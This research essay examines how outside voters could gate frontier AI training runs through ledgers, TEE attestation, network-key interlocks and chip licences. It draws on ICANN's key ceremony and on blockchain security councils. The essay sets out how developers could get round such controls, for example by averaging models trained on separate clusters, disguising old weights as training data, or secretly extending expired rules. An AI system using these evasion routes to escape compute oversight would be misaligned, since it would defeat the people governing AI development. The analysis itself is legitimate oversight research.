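The board expected that without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would start failing in July and cause widespread outages. It said the facilities "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. The internal committee had changed the practice statement on 6 April to permit this, and the board gave its approval ten days later. ICANN consulted the officers, the outside auditor and Verisign, but it did not have to hold a formal public consultation.

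ICANN staff considered drilling the officers' boxes but decided to ask for the keys instead, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Four of the seven officers wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room that day worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The officers followed on a private video call, where they could object, and the public could watch a livestream.

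The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. ICANN kept the later ones and planned to release them a quarter at a time, so it would not need another ceremony until about February 2021. Davies explained in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that this gave ICANN more time to deal with the pandemic. It also left the officers no further occasion in 2020 to withhold their cooperation. IANA's current policy allows signing this far ahead in an emergency if Verisign consents and the executives of both organisations approve, so the outside consent comes from a partner company rather than from the officers.

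When Davies described the plan on a public mailing list in March, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that confidence did not rest solely on the officers, because anyone could watch the proceedings and an outside firm audited them. Both points seem right. ICANN could produce valid signatures without the officers in the room, but it had reason to care whether people thought it had behaved properly.

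### If the officers had refused

These accounts of the ceremonies show that ICANN could probably have gone ahead in April 2020 even if the four officers had refused to send their keys. It had the equipment, a locksmith's method it had used two months earlier, and an internal committee that could change the rules. The officers agreed to send their keys, however, so ICANN did not override a veto, and the accounts don't record any officer refusing to take part.

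Davies's list of contingency ideas also included appointing new officers to replace those who couldn't travel, or working with fewer than three. All of these would work just as well against officers who stayed away on purpose. ICANN had honest reasons for wanting them, and any scheme for a training cluster would need some provision for voters who fall ill or can't be reached. But ICANN, as the operator, also decided when an emergency was serious enough to use them, and Davies acknowledged that it had not clearly defined those conditions in advance.

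Independence also conflicts with reliability. ICANN spread the officers around the world to make collusion harder, but Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from a pandemic. A cluster scheme with voters in several rival countries might face this problem more often, since a diplomatic crisis could have the same effect as a travel ban.

The exception outlasted the first lockdowns. ICANN staff proposed in *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* to run the first ceremony of 2021 in a similar way. The 2025 policy still requires emergency procedures for when too few volunteers are available.

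Going ahead against the officers' wishes would still have damaged trust in ICANN. Its board listed loss of community trust among the main risks of opening the boxes even with the officers' consent, and promised full recordings and an outside audit to limit that risk. DNSSEC is useful only while operators of the internet's lookup servers trust the root key, and they could turn off the checks if they stopped trusting it. Any objection from the officers would have been public almost immediately, since they were on the call and the ceremony was streaming live. ICANN was therefore under pressure to keep the officers' support, even though it could open the boxes without them.

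That pressure had limits, because refusing would have been hard for the officers too. If they had held out and ICANN had respected their decision, internet users around the world would have suffered the outages. It is hard to imagine volunteers insisting on a veto then. Blocking a training run would mainly hurt the developer, so voters might be more willing to do it.

But a developer also depends less on outsiders' trust than ICANN does. ICANN's signatures are useful only if it publishes them and other people accept them. A developer that trains a model for its own purposes can use it whether or not the voters approve, and it doesn't normally broadcast what happens in its data centre. Ignoring a no vote would do the developer comparable harm only if customers, regulators or chip suppliers could find out and were prepared to act.

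## How could the same votes gate a training run?

CCF's voting system could be used on a training cluster almost unchanged. It is harder to find something that a "no" vote could deny a developer that already has its own machines, data and code.

### A design from published parts

Nobody appears to have built the design below, though others have built or described each of its parts. The ballots come from CCF, the checks on machines from commercial TEEs, and the encrypted network from the flexHEG report by Petrie and Aarne. Suppose a developer wants to train on 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with eight in each.

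1. The voters open a small ledger of perhaps five nodes. It has tables of approved code measurements, approved devices and the terms of each run, such as the largest number of servers and an end date. Changing any table takes a vote.
2. Each server starts up and attests to the ledger. On the system that Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the Intel processor signs a measurement of the software present at launch, and the NVIDIA accelerators supply a report of their own.
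3. The ledger compares the attestation with its tables. If they match, it issues a credential, a signed certificate that names the device, the code, the run and an expiry time one hour away.
4. Servers exchange encryption keys for the cluster's network, but only with servers that hold a valid credential for the same run.
5. Training starts. The servers send data to each other over their own fast network and contact the ledger again only to renew their credentials.

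Training traffic has to stay off the ledger because CCF copies every change to every ledger node. This works for bank transfers, but servers in a training run exchange huge volumes of gradients, the corrections that each step makes to the model. Renewals are a much lighter load. If 12,500 servers each renew once an hour, the ledger receives three or four requests a second.

The short expiry also deals with a weakness in CCF, where an operator can switch off the ledger to keep a removal vote from taking effect. With a short expiry, switching off the ledger ends the renewals, and the run stops within the hour. But an accidental fault in the ledger would stop the run too, so the developer would probably ask for a longer expiry. Petrie and Aarne describe the same trade-off for chip licences. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for three months, while very frequent renewals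 would burden operators. Expiry also depends on a clock that the operator can't turn back.

### What a refusal withholds

If the ledger did not issue credentials, a developer could still train without them on current NVIDIA hardware, much as the owner of Graphcore's experimental chip could return it to its normal mode. On the machines that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode consists of a setting on each accelerator and a choice of virtual machine at launch. Whoever launches the machine can skip both and train normally.

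One way to make the refusal matter is to keep the model's weights, the numbers it learns, inside TEEs. The approved trainer would create them there and encrypt every checkpoint with a key that only servers with a credential receive. If the voters stopped the renewals, the developer would be left with files it couldn't read. It could start again in normal mode, so it would lose almost nothing on the first day of a run, but three months of computing after three months.

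The protection ends as soon as someone takes out a readable copy, and developers have ordinary reasons to want one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta investigated a fault that had corrupted a model without any error message. They found that 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly spiked, and used this to identify the faulty server. Inside a TEE, they could have done this only with diagnostic tools that the voters had also approved. NVIDIA's confidential mode already disables some of the usual tools for studying performance because they could leak protected data.

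The weights would also have to stay in TEEs after training, when customers use the model. The gate doesn't cover older models, so a developer with a readable copy of last year's model could continue training it without asking anybody.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Another option is to withhold the encryption keys for the cluster's network. A frontier run needs thousands of servers to exchange gradients quickly, so a server that can't decrypt its neighbours' messages is of little use to the run. This works only if the developer can't turn the encryption off, which flexHEG's hardware is meant to ensure.

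Petrie and Aarne want the design of the guarantee processor to be open source, so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor must be able to monitor the accelerator and stop it. In the design they develop furthest, the processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The interlock can read, encrypt or block anything that passes through. It treats the accelerator as a black box, so the voters don't have to rely on the accelerator's own circuits for accurate reports. A tamper-resistant enclosure around the interlock and the accelerator would make it hard for the owner to bypass the interlock.

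Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming a cluster has a place for outside approval:

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices it needs to send to.
3. It asks an outside governance system for permission. If the system agrees, it returns an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to the recipients.
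5. The recipients can check that the sender has approval before they load its key and start decrypting its data.

In the design above, the voting ledger would be the governance system in step 3. The protocol also works without a governance system, since each device can look up the public keys in a local table. Outside votes are therefore optional in flexHEG, and somebody would have to insist on them.

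For speed, each device uses one session key for all its recipients. A single compromised device could therefore read or forge traffic from every sender whose key it holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries.

The interlock's position determines what a vote can control. Petrie and Aarne think the network interface card is the most promising place, because outside firms may be able to modify or replace it. Amazon's Nitro cards already act as a security boundary there. But the card only handles traffic that leaves the server, while nearby accelerators exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. On an H100, NVLink carries about 900 gigabytes a second, and the route to the wider network carries about 128. An interlock on the card could keep servers from forming a cluster, but it couldn't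 stop accelerators connected by NVLink from working together, and NVIDIA's newest racks connect 72 of them this way.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes two simpler ways to limit connections between chips. In a "fixed set", the chips in a pod communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside it. With an "adjustable cap", each chip limits how many others it will exchange data with, and only a trusted authority can raise the limit. A vote could set the cap. As with network keys, a developer could get around both methods by training copies of one model on separate clusters and occasionally averaging the results. If it compromised a few devices, it could use them to carry the averages between clusters.

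### Chip licences

Chip licensing withholds the computing itself. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of work. The meter counts the work, for example in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip until a new licence arrives.

The file must also work only once and on only one device, so it names that device and carries a serial number that must be higher than the last one the chip accepted. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that nobody can modify. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already own.

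For a licence to work as a vote, the chip would have to check several signatures. Petrie and Aarne give short sample code for checking that at least k of n signers have approved an update to the guarantee processor. The same check should work for licences, although O'Gara and colleagues still list having several parties issue licences as a research topic. A licence can also specify the oldest software version it will work with, so an owner who refuses an update eventually can't use the chip.

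A developer also uses its accelerators to serve customers and run small experiments. If voters could only license a chip for everything or for nothing, rejecting one training run might shut down the company, so they would probably hesitate to do it. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum level of use that nobody can revoke. Setting it too high would make the votes ineffective, and setting it too low would hardly differ from having no minimum. Fixing a security flaw in the minimum version would also require the owner's cooperation.

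| Gate | What a refusal withholds | What the developer can still do | What the hardware must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight keys | The partly trained model | Start again with its own code and data | A TEE that covers every accelerator in the run |
| Network keys | Fast connections between servers | Use each server or rack on its own | An interlock that the owner can't bypass |
| Chip licences | Computing time | Use any permitted minimum, or chips that need no licence | A meter and a throttle on every chip |

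Weight keys seem to be the weakest gate for a developer that owns everything, although they are the closest to existing products. Combining network keys with licences looks more useful. The licence could allow ordinary work on a limited number of connected chips and require votes only above that number, so a refusal would stop the large run without interrupting the rest of the business.

Nobody sells this hardware yet. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when the manufacturer started work. They thought a modified network card or a firmware change might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

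### Machines fail faster than people can vote

Large clusters break often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator), an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them, roughly six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. The cluster had doubled in size but failures came only slightly more often, so the machines had evidently become more reliable.

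Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 80 failures a day. That daily count is nearly three times what the rate at 32,000 GPUs would predict, and they call the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is best treated as approximate. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar, separate estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would see its first failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

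Most large runs are synchronous, so every GPU has to be working for any of them to make progress. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes of useful work, or 44% of the time. If each replacement server also had to wait an hour for a vote, failures would arrive faster than approvals and the run would make hardly any progress.

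Meta's solution divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training a full copy of the model on different data. When a server fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. The stall falls to about three minutes and useful time rises to 80%. A delay therefore wastes less computing time, but a group of thousands of GPUs would still sit idle while the voters considered one server.

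The voters would therefore have to approve machines by class and in advance. They could accept up to 12,500 servers at once, provided that each is a certain model, has its device keys on the delivery list and runs recent enough firmware. The list would include spares, so when a server failed, a spare would attest and receive a credential within moments, without a new vote. Meta already keeps some GPUs on standby, because asking its private cloud for replacements could take up to five minutes. Many interruptions don't need a spare. Salpekar and colleagues write that rebooting usually fixed faults in the operating system, and a rebooted server keeps its device key.

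The limit on the number of servers stops the developer from using its spares to enlarge the cluster. The limit needs some slack because a failed server's credential stays valid until it expires. With 80 failures a day and about half an hour left on the average failed server's credential, one or two of these credentials would still be valid at a time, so an allowance of a dozen servers should be plenty.

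O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips as an open question, and note that it may be especially difficult for a fixed set. But under class approval, the voters would no longer examine each machine before it joined, so a tampered-with server could get in if its keys were on the list. They could remove it from the list later, and the ledger would then not renew its credential.

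### Code changes every day

The Llama 3 run also had 47 planned interruptions in its 54 days, about six a week, for reasons that included firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes software that keeps training running through interruptions, adds bug fixes, driver updates and urgent security patches. Under a strict vote on hashes, many of these changes would need approval, and a government that took a week to decide could face about six new requests before it answered the first.

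AI tools probably make the training code change more often. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how often the training code changes. But if models can write code faster than the developer's own engineers can read it, outside voters who have to read every version will fall further behind.

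The voters could respond by separating a small core from the rest of the software. The core would hold the keys, check the terms of the run, count the steps and encrypt the checkpoints. It should rarely change, so the voters could review each version and approve its hash. The developer could change everything else as often as it liked, within limits the core enforces, and the ledger would record the hash of each version for later inspection.

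Petrie and Aarne describe something similar, in which developers can reach the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. They also suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a parameter within an agreed range might take fewer signatures.

The developer's own code must not be able to bypass this division. If the part that changes daily can overwrite the core or read its keys, the developer has the same loophole as an operator in CCF who may update code on their own. Keeping the two parts separate may be difficult because training software gets much of its speed from direct control over the accelerators.

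### What a hash leaves open

Even if outsiders vote on every version of the training software, approving only its hash means approving every run it can perform. The same program can usually train a small test model in an afternoon or a frontier model over several months, depending on a configuration file that sets the model's size, the data, the number of steps and the starting checkpoint. An attestation of the software present at launch doesn't cover files that the program reads afterwards.

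The credential could therefore include hashes of the configuration, the dataset and the starting checkpoint, and the core would not run with anything else. This works well for a fixed collection of text, but less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training material during the run and that material can't be hashed in advance. The voters would have to approve the process that produces it instead. Hashes also don't reveal what is in a dataset, so somebody would still have to inspect it.

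The length of a run needs a separate limit. If the core only counted steps, a developer might stop at the limit and start another run from the result. Petrie and Aarne propose counting the arithmetic operations that could have contributed to each result. Every interlock keeps a log with one running total for each accelerator, and sends the log with any data. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher total for those in both.

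The separate totals prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single counter, B's count would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate totals, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data it travels with.

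A developer could still bring in an earlier run's weights from outside the cluster by disguising them as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should vouch for incoming data, or that the hardware should delay it. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations and the delay were three months, they calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months, though a patient developer could still do it.

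### What the hardware supported in late 2026

NVIDIA's confidential computing has expanded since the flexHEG reports came out, though mainly within a server or a rack.

NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode for Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100, in which each protected virtual machine gets one GPU. Another mode, Protected PCIe, is generally available for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. In the next generation, Blackwell, the GPUs in a server can encrypt the NVLink traffic between them.

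Asad and Grunseid, whose firm Confidential.ai appears to sell confidential computing, measured the cost of training on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. They ran each job with and without protection on the same machine:

| Model and number format | Unprotected step | Protected step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
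| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between the GPUs, since the arithmetic ran as fast as before. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 90-day run to about 102 days. A developer might accept that under legal pressure, but 13% is well above the low single digits that the same tests found for well-configured inference (using a finished model). NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of unprotected performance, but it also focuses on inference.

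Connections between servers are a bigger problem for a cluster-wide vote. Normally the network card reads directly from the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. They didn't measure training across servers, but the slowdown could be severe, because the protected path between a GPU and its processor ran at about 10 gigabytes a second and a modern network card can handle up to 100. A new standard called TDISP would let a GPU and a network card share one protected area, so data should be able to move directly between them again, but the system they tested didn't support it yet.

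NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain covering 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A rack could then attest and receive credentials as a unit, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400 racks, and the voters would still depend on protected links between racks. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production, and it also advertises a "Confidential Bare Metal" product for frontier model builders. There appear to be no independent measurements of training on either product.

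Outsiders would also have trouble checking the system they relied on. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), of IBM Research and Ohio State University, reported that NVIDIA's system has proprietary components and undocumented functions. Voters could confirm that an attestation was genuine without being able to review everything it depends on.

Some developers also use several makes of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post on a personal newsletter, elsiejang1 writes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A ledger that accepted only NVIDIA's attestations could not admit the TPUs, so the developer could keep training on them without a vote.

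## Who should hold the votes, and how many should be needed?

Network keys and chip licences would enforce a careless approval as strictly as a careful one, so it matters a great deal who holds the votes. Sastry and colleagues suggested regulators, auditors or an international body, and wrote that the holders should have an incentive to assess a run's risk accurately. It is hard to find a candidate who clearly has that incentive.

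### What each voter knows and wants

A government has the strongest claim to a vote, because it is responsible for public safety and can punish a developer that ignores the result. But it often knows less about a run than the other candidates for a vote. Regulators depend on developers' own reports of computing use, and Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only by agreement with the developers. Governments also have aims besides safety, such as helping their own industry, and Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to use state power for their own ends. A government's position can also change quickly. A US order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs, and a new administration revoked it 15 months later.

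An auditor could know much more, if the developer lets it in. Ansari describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but Brundage and colleagues thought the highest levels were not yet feasible. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays also depends on the developer for work, and knows that the developer can hire a more agreeable firm next year. A regulator could end that dependence by paying auditors from a levy on all developers. The auditor would then depend on the regulator instead, so their votes might not be independent of each other.

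Among partner firms, a cloud company that rents out the machines can tell roughly what a run involves without reading any code. Its records show the number and type of accelerators, the hours they ran, how the network connects them and how much power they draw. According to Ansari, classifiers using such signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who disguises the work. The cloud company also earns more when runs go ahead. Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulation determine who gets access and have the cloud company carry out those rules. A rival developer would have the opposite bias, since it gains from delays and from any technical details it sees. In the hard case, where the developer owns the data centre, there is no cloud company. The partner might be a chip supplier or an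 investor, and both would usually profit if the run were approved.

The developer knows the most about its training run but also has the strongest interest in getting it approved. Counting its vote towards approval would only reduce the number of outsiders it has to convince. The developer does have a fair claim to some protection against code that outsiders want to install on its machines, because hostile code could steal the model. Davidad (David Dalrymple) separates these two interests in his talk *flexHEG*, where the governing authority may control which computations a chip will run, but the owner must be able to trust that no later update will let anyone secretly read or alter its data.

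Building that protection into the hardware seems better than giving the developer a veto over updates. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a way around the rules and then refuses to sign any change. A developer with a veto could protect a loophole in the same way.

### What the threshold decides

With n voters and a threshold of k, any k voters can approve a proposal. Any n − k + 1 can block it, because only k − 1 others remain. (Aarne and Petrie give the size of a blocking group as n − k, which is one too few.)

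Suppose the developer finds a security hole and asks five voters to approve a patch, and each independently has a 95% chance of answering in time. All five answer with probability 0.95^5, or 0.774. A 4-of-5 rule also succeeds in the five cases where exactly one voter is missing, which adds 5 × 0.95^4 × 0.05, or 0.204. A 3-of-5 rule also succeeds in the ten cases where exactly two are missing, which adds another 0.021.

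A lower threshold also makes it easier to pass something harmful. Suppose each voter independently has a 5% chance of approving a dishonest proposal, because of a bribe, a stolen key or carelessness. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for voters of this kind.

| Threshold | Voters needed to block | Chance that an urgent patch passes | Chance that a dishonest proposal passes |
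|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.774 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.977 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.999 | 1 in 860 |

Requiring unanimity protects very well against dishonest proposals, but it would leave the hole unpatched almost a quarter of the time. On these numbers, 4-of-5 looks like the best compromise.

Engineers working on the Ethereum blockchain face a similar choice. Rollups process transactions outside the main blockchain and post the results to it, and many have a security council that can overrule the software if it goes wrong. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, compared two councils, assuming that each member independently has a 10% chance of being "broken", which covers both refusing to sign the right thing and signing the wrong thing. A 4-of-7 council has a 0.27% chance of having enough broken members to force through a wrong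 answer, and the same number can stop it from acting. A 6-of-8 council has only a 0.002% chance of forcing through a wrong answer, but a 3.8% chance of having the three broken members needed to stop it from acting. The 6-of-8 council is therefore over 100 times less likely to force through a wrong answer, but about 14 times more likely to be unable to act.

Whether getting stuck is dangerous depends on what happens when a vote fails. The *Stages update* from L2BEAT, which rates rollups, gives the example of OP Mainnet. The foundation behind it could switch to a mode in which only the foundation submitted results. A 13-member council then had a week to reverse a false result, which took 10 votes. To steal the funds, the foundation would have needed to bribe only four members to do nothing. If reversal had required all 13 votes, bribing one member would have been enough.

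If a training run continues until the voters stop it, a high threshold favours the developer, which has to win over only a blocking minority. If the run stops unless the voters renew it, a high threshold favours caution. Aarne and Petrie use a low renewal threshold to protect chip owners in one version of their licences. A signature from any one of several major states keeps a chip working, so disabling it requires all of those states to refuse.

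### When several voters are really one

The probabilities above, like IANA's odds of a dishonest key ceremony, hold only if people fail independently. Buterin warns that council members have "common mode failures", because they could collude, or one attacker could coerce or hack them all in the same way.

The Ronin Network, which handled funds for the game Axie Infinity, shows that requiring several keys does not ensure several independent holders. Fortune (2022) reported that every withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. In November 2021 Axie DAO, a separate organisation with a fifth validator, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. Halborn, a security firm, found that the arrangement ended a month later but that nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could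 therefore produce all five signatures, and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company noticed six days later.

An outside hacker did this, but Sky Mavis could have done the same with the keys it had. Its formal share of the votes was one short of the number needed to approve withdrawals alone.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* counts all addresses belonging to one entity as a single participant, then finds the smallest number of entities that could reach the threshold. This method would have exposed most of the problem. For Ronin that number was two, since Sky Mavis needed only one other validator, and the forgotten permission reduced it to one. L2BEAT requires at least eight participants and a 75% threshold, and asks for members from different companies and jurisdictions. Buterin adds that at least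 three of the eight must come from outside the main organisation, which leaves that organisation with at most five of the six votes it needs.

For a training cluster, the voters who depend on the developer must likewise number fewer than k. Suppose three of the five voters are an auditor that the developer pays, a chip supplier that relies on its orders and an investor. If the three always vote together, the probabilities become:

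| Threshold | Chance that an urgent patch passes | Chance that a dishonest proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.857 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.948 | 1 in 205 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.950 | 1 in 20 |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the bloc can pass a dishonest proposal without the other two, so the risk rises from 1 in 860 to 1 in 20. The 4-of-5 rule still requires one vote from outside the bloc, but its risk is about 160 times what it was. Unanimity becomes more reliable for patches, because three of the five answers now arrive or fail together.

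The hard part of drawing up a table like this is finding out who the blocs are. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a proposal for another rollup's council, treats identity checks mainly as a matter of legal compliance because they can't show whether members act for themselves. Voters on a frontier cluster would at least need to disclose their funding, their contracts with the developer and anyone allowed to sign for them. Governments can also create blocs. If the regulator, the auditor and the chip supplier are all in one country, its government may be able to pressure all three.

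### How to keep the rules up to date

Aarne and Petrie have published some of the most detailed rules for votes of this kind. Their approvers are major states or blocs, all of which must sign each firmware update. The approvers' public keys are built into every guarantee processor during assembly. An update might contain a rule, suggested by Petrie and colleagues, that blocks further training of certain models unless they pass regular evaluations.

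Requiring unanimity prevents a coalition from writing rules for its own benefit, such as slowing down a type of chip that mainly one state uses or forcing the leading state to share its technology. But it also means a new restriction passes only when the approver least worried about the risk accepts it. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a high tolerance for risk, and it takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest smaller states could share one collective vote, which would give them a stake without adding many more vetoes.

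A chip owner who disliked a new rule might not install the update containing it, so each update expires after a set time, such as three months. Early versions might last only one month, since they are likely to contain bugs. The chip locks when its internal clock reaches the expiry date. This keeps everyone on current rules, but it also lets an approver shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next update. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips would gain most from refusing, because only its chips would still work.

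Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority of the approvers extend the life of the current update. This stops a single approver from using a refusal to sign as leverage over the others, but a majority could cheat. Suppose everyone signs a stricter update, and a majority then secretly signs an extension of the old one for use in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

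They consider three remedies:

- Requiring more signatures for an extension would make secret deals harder, but it would also make hostage-taking easier. Even with only three approvers and a simple majority, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third.
- Chips could attest to the version they are running. A state might still claim that some chips were lost in transit when they were really in a secret data centre.
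- Each approver's signing key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so the approver couldn't secretly sign two conflicting versions. The details need more research.

If the approvers can't agree on an extension either, the chips could return to a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking. The baseline would always allow small computations, and perhaps also running models that the approvers had already found safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It would limit the damage from a dispute and stop the approvers from banning ordinary work. But it would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware, and major states would probably still not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

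They also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Buyers would not have to fear that a later update would make their chips report to a foreign authority. The simplest way to build one is to make updates optional, since owners will install only those that give them more freedom. But owners could also refuse a patch that closed a security hole, and the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. A ratchet makes more sense if the rules start out very strict. After a major AI accident, for example, the first version might ban all runs above a moderate size, and later versions might add exceptions. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make runs below the limit dangerous.

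### A quorum that can change the quorum

Ministries merge, audit firms close and people lose keys, so the list of voters can't stay fixed for the life of the hardware. Davidad argues that a quorum must be able to change the quorum. One or a few governments could then start a scheme and add others later without manufacturing new chips. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), which concerns shared control of digital assets, also treats a change of members as an operation that existing members must authorise.

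Changing who holds the votes should require at least as many votes as any decision the change could affect. If a training run needs four of five votes but only three are needed to replace a voter, three supporters could replace an objector with an ally who supplies the fourth vote, so the real threshold would be three.

If such changes require unanimity, a voter that has lost its key can't be replaced, because its own signature would be needed. One answer would be to let four of the five replace a voter that has been silent for, say, 60 days, after a public notice that gives it time to object. Without the notice, a developer could time a request for when a critical voter was likely to be absent.

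Davidad also wants voters to be able to give up a power irreversibly, for example by promising never to restrict a certain kind of computation. Aarne and Petrie think such promises would make lower thresholds more acceptable, but doubt anyone could write most of them precisely enough for a chip to enforce. It is hard to define in code what it means for a future rule to disadvantage one state.

His specification would allow policy updates roughly every ten minutes, partly so that the system could respond to an AI catastrophe. No government could consider a proposal that quickly. The voters would probably have to approve emergency responses in advance and let a smaller group or an automatic test trigger them.

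### From states to a single company

Aarne and Petrie's approvers are states, most of which would have their own chips. If an update expires, they all lose computing power, which gives each a reason to compromise. In a single company's cluster, only the developer's machines would stop. A foreign ministry could let an approval lapse and lose almost nothing, so letting a majority extend approvals would be more important than it is among states with their own chips.

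Requiring unanimity would also have a different effect on a cluster than it has among the states. The states vote on new restrictions, so the least cautious state can block them. The voters on a cluster would be deciding whether to permit a run, so the most cautious voter could block it. A developer that copied the states' rule without noticing this difference could end up with a much stricter system than it expected.

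The developer also has an opportunity to cheat that outside voters lack, because it has a data centre in which to keep using old rules. It would need only a majority to sign an extension quietly. To prevent this, the chips could accept an extension only with a receipt from the public ledger, so that the other voters would see it.

Three months is also about as long as an entire frontier training run, so the vote behind the hourly credentials described earlier might have to expire after a month, though the credentials would still renew automatically for individual machines. An auditor also lacks the leverage of a state, which can back up a refusal with sanctions or a threat to leave the agreement, so the auditor's vote would need a law or a contract behind it.

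The decisions on a cluster also vary a lot in importance. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* describes policies that require more approvals for larger transactions, and a cluster could do something similar. With five outside voters and none for the developer, the rules might look like this:

| Decision | Votes needed | Voters who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a server with one from an approved class | None | None |
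| Pause a run for one day | Any 1 | All 5, by not using the power |
| Extend the current approval for a month | 3 of 5 | Any 3 |
| Install an urgent patch in the core software | 3 of 5 | Any 3 |
| Start a run above an agreed size | 4 of 5 | Any 2 |
| Replace a voter or change a threshold | 4 of 5, after public notice | Any 2 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The row for urgent patches is the weakest because it reopens CCF's code-update loophole. Three voters could approve a "patch" that removes the four-vote rule for large runs.

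### Vetoes, delays and secrets

Sastry and colleagues worry that each veto-holder would have enormous power over technical progress, and this worry is strongest under unanimity. In the table above, one voter can delay a run but can't prevent it. If each voter could pause a run for one day in every 30, all five acting in turn could stop it for at most five days in every 30, or a sixth of the time. L2BEAT requires similar limits on emergency pauses by groups outside the security council, including an expiry date and a waiting period before the next pause. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, several large rollups, including Base and OP Mainnet, already have a pause that expires automatically.

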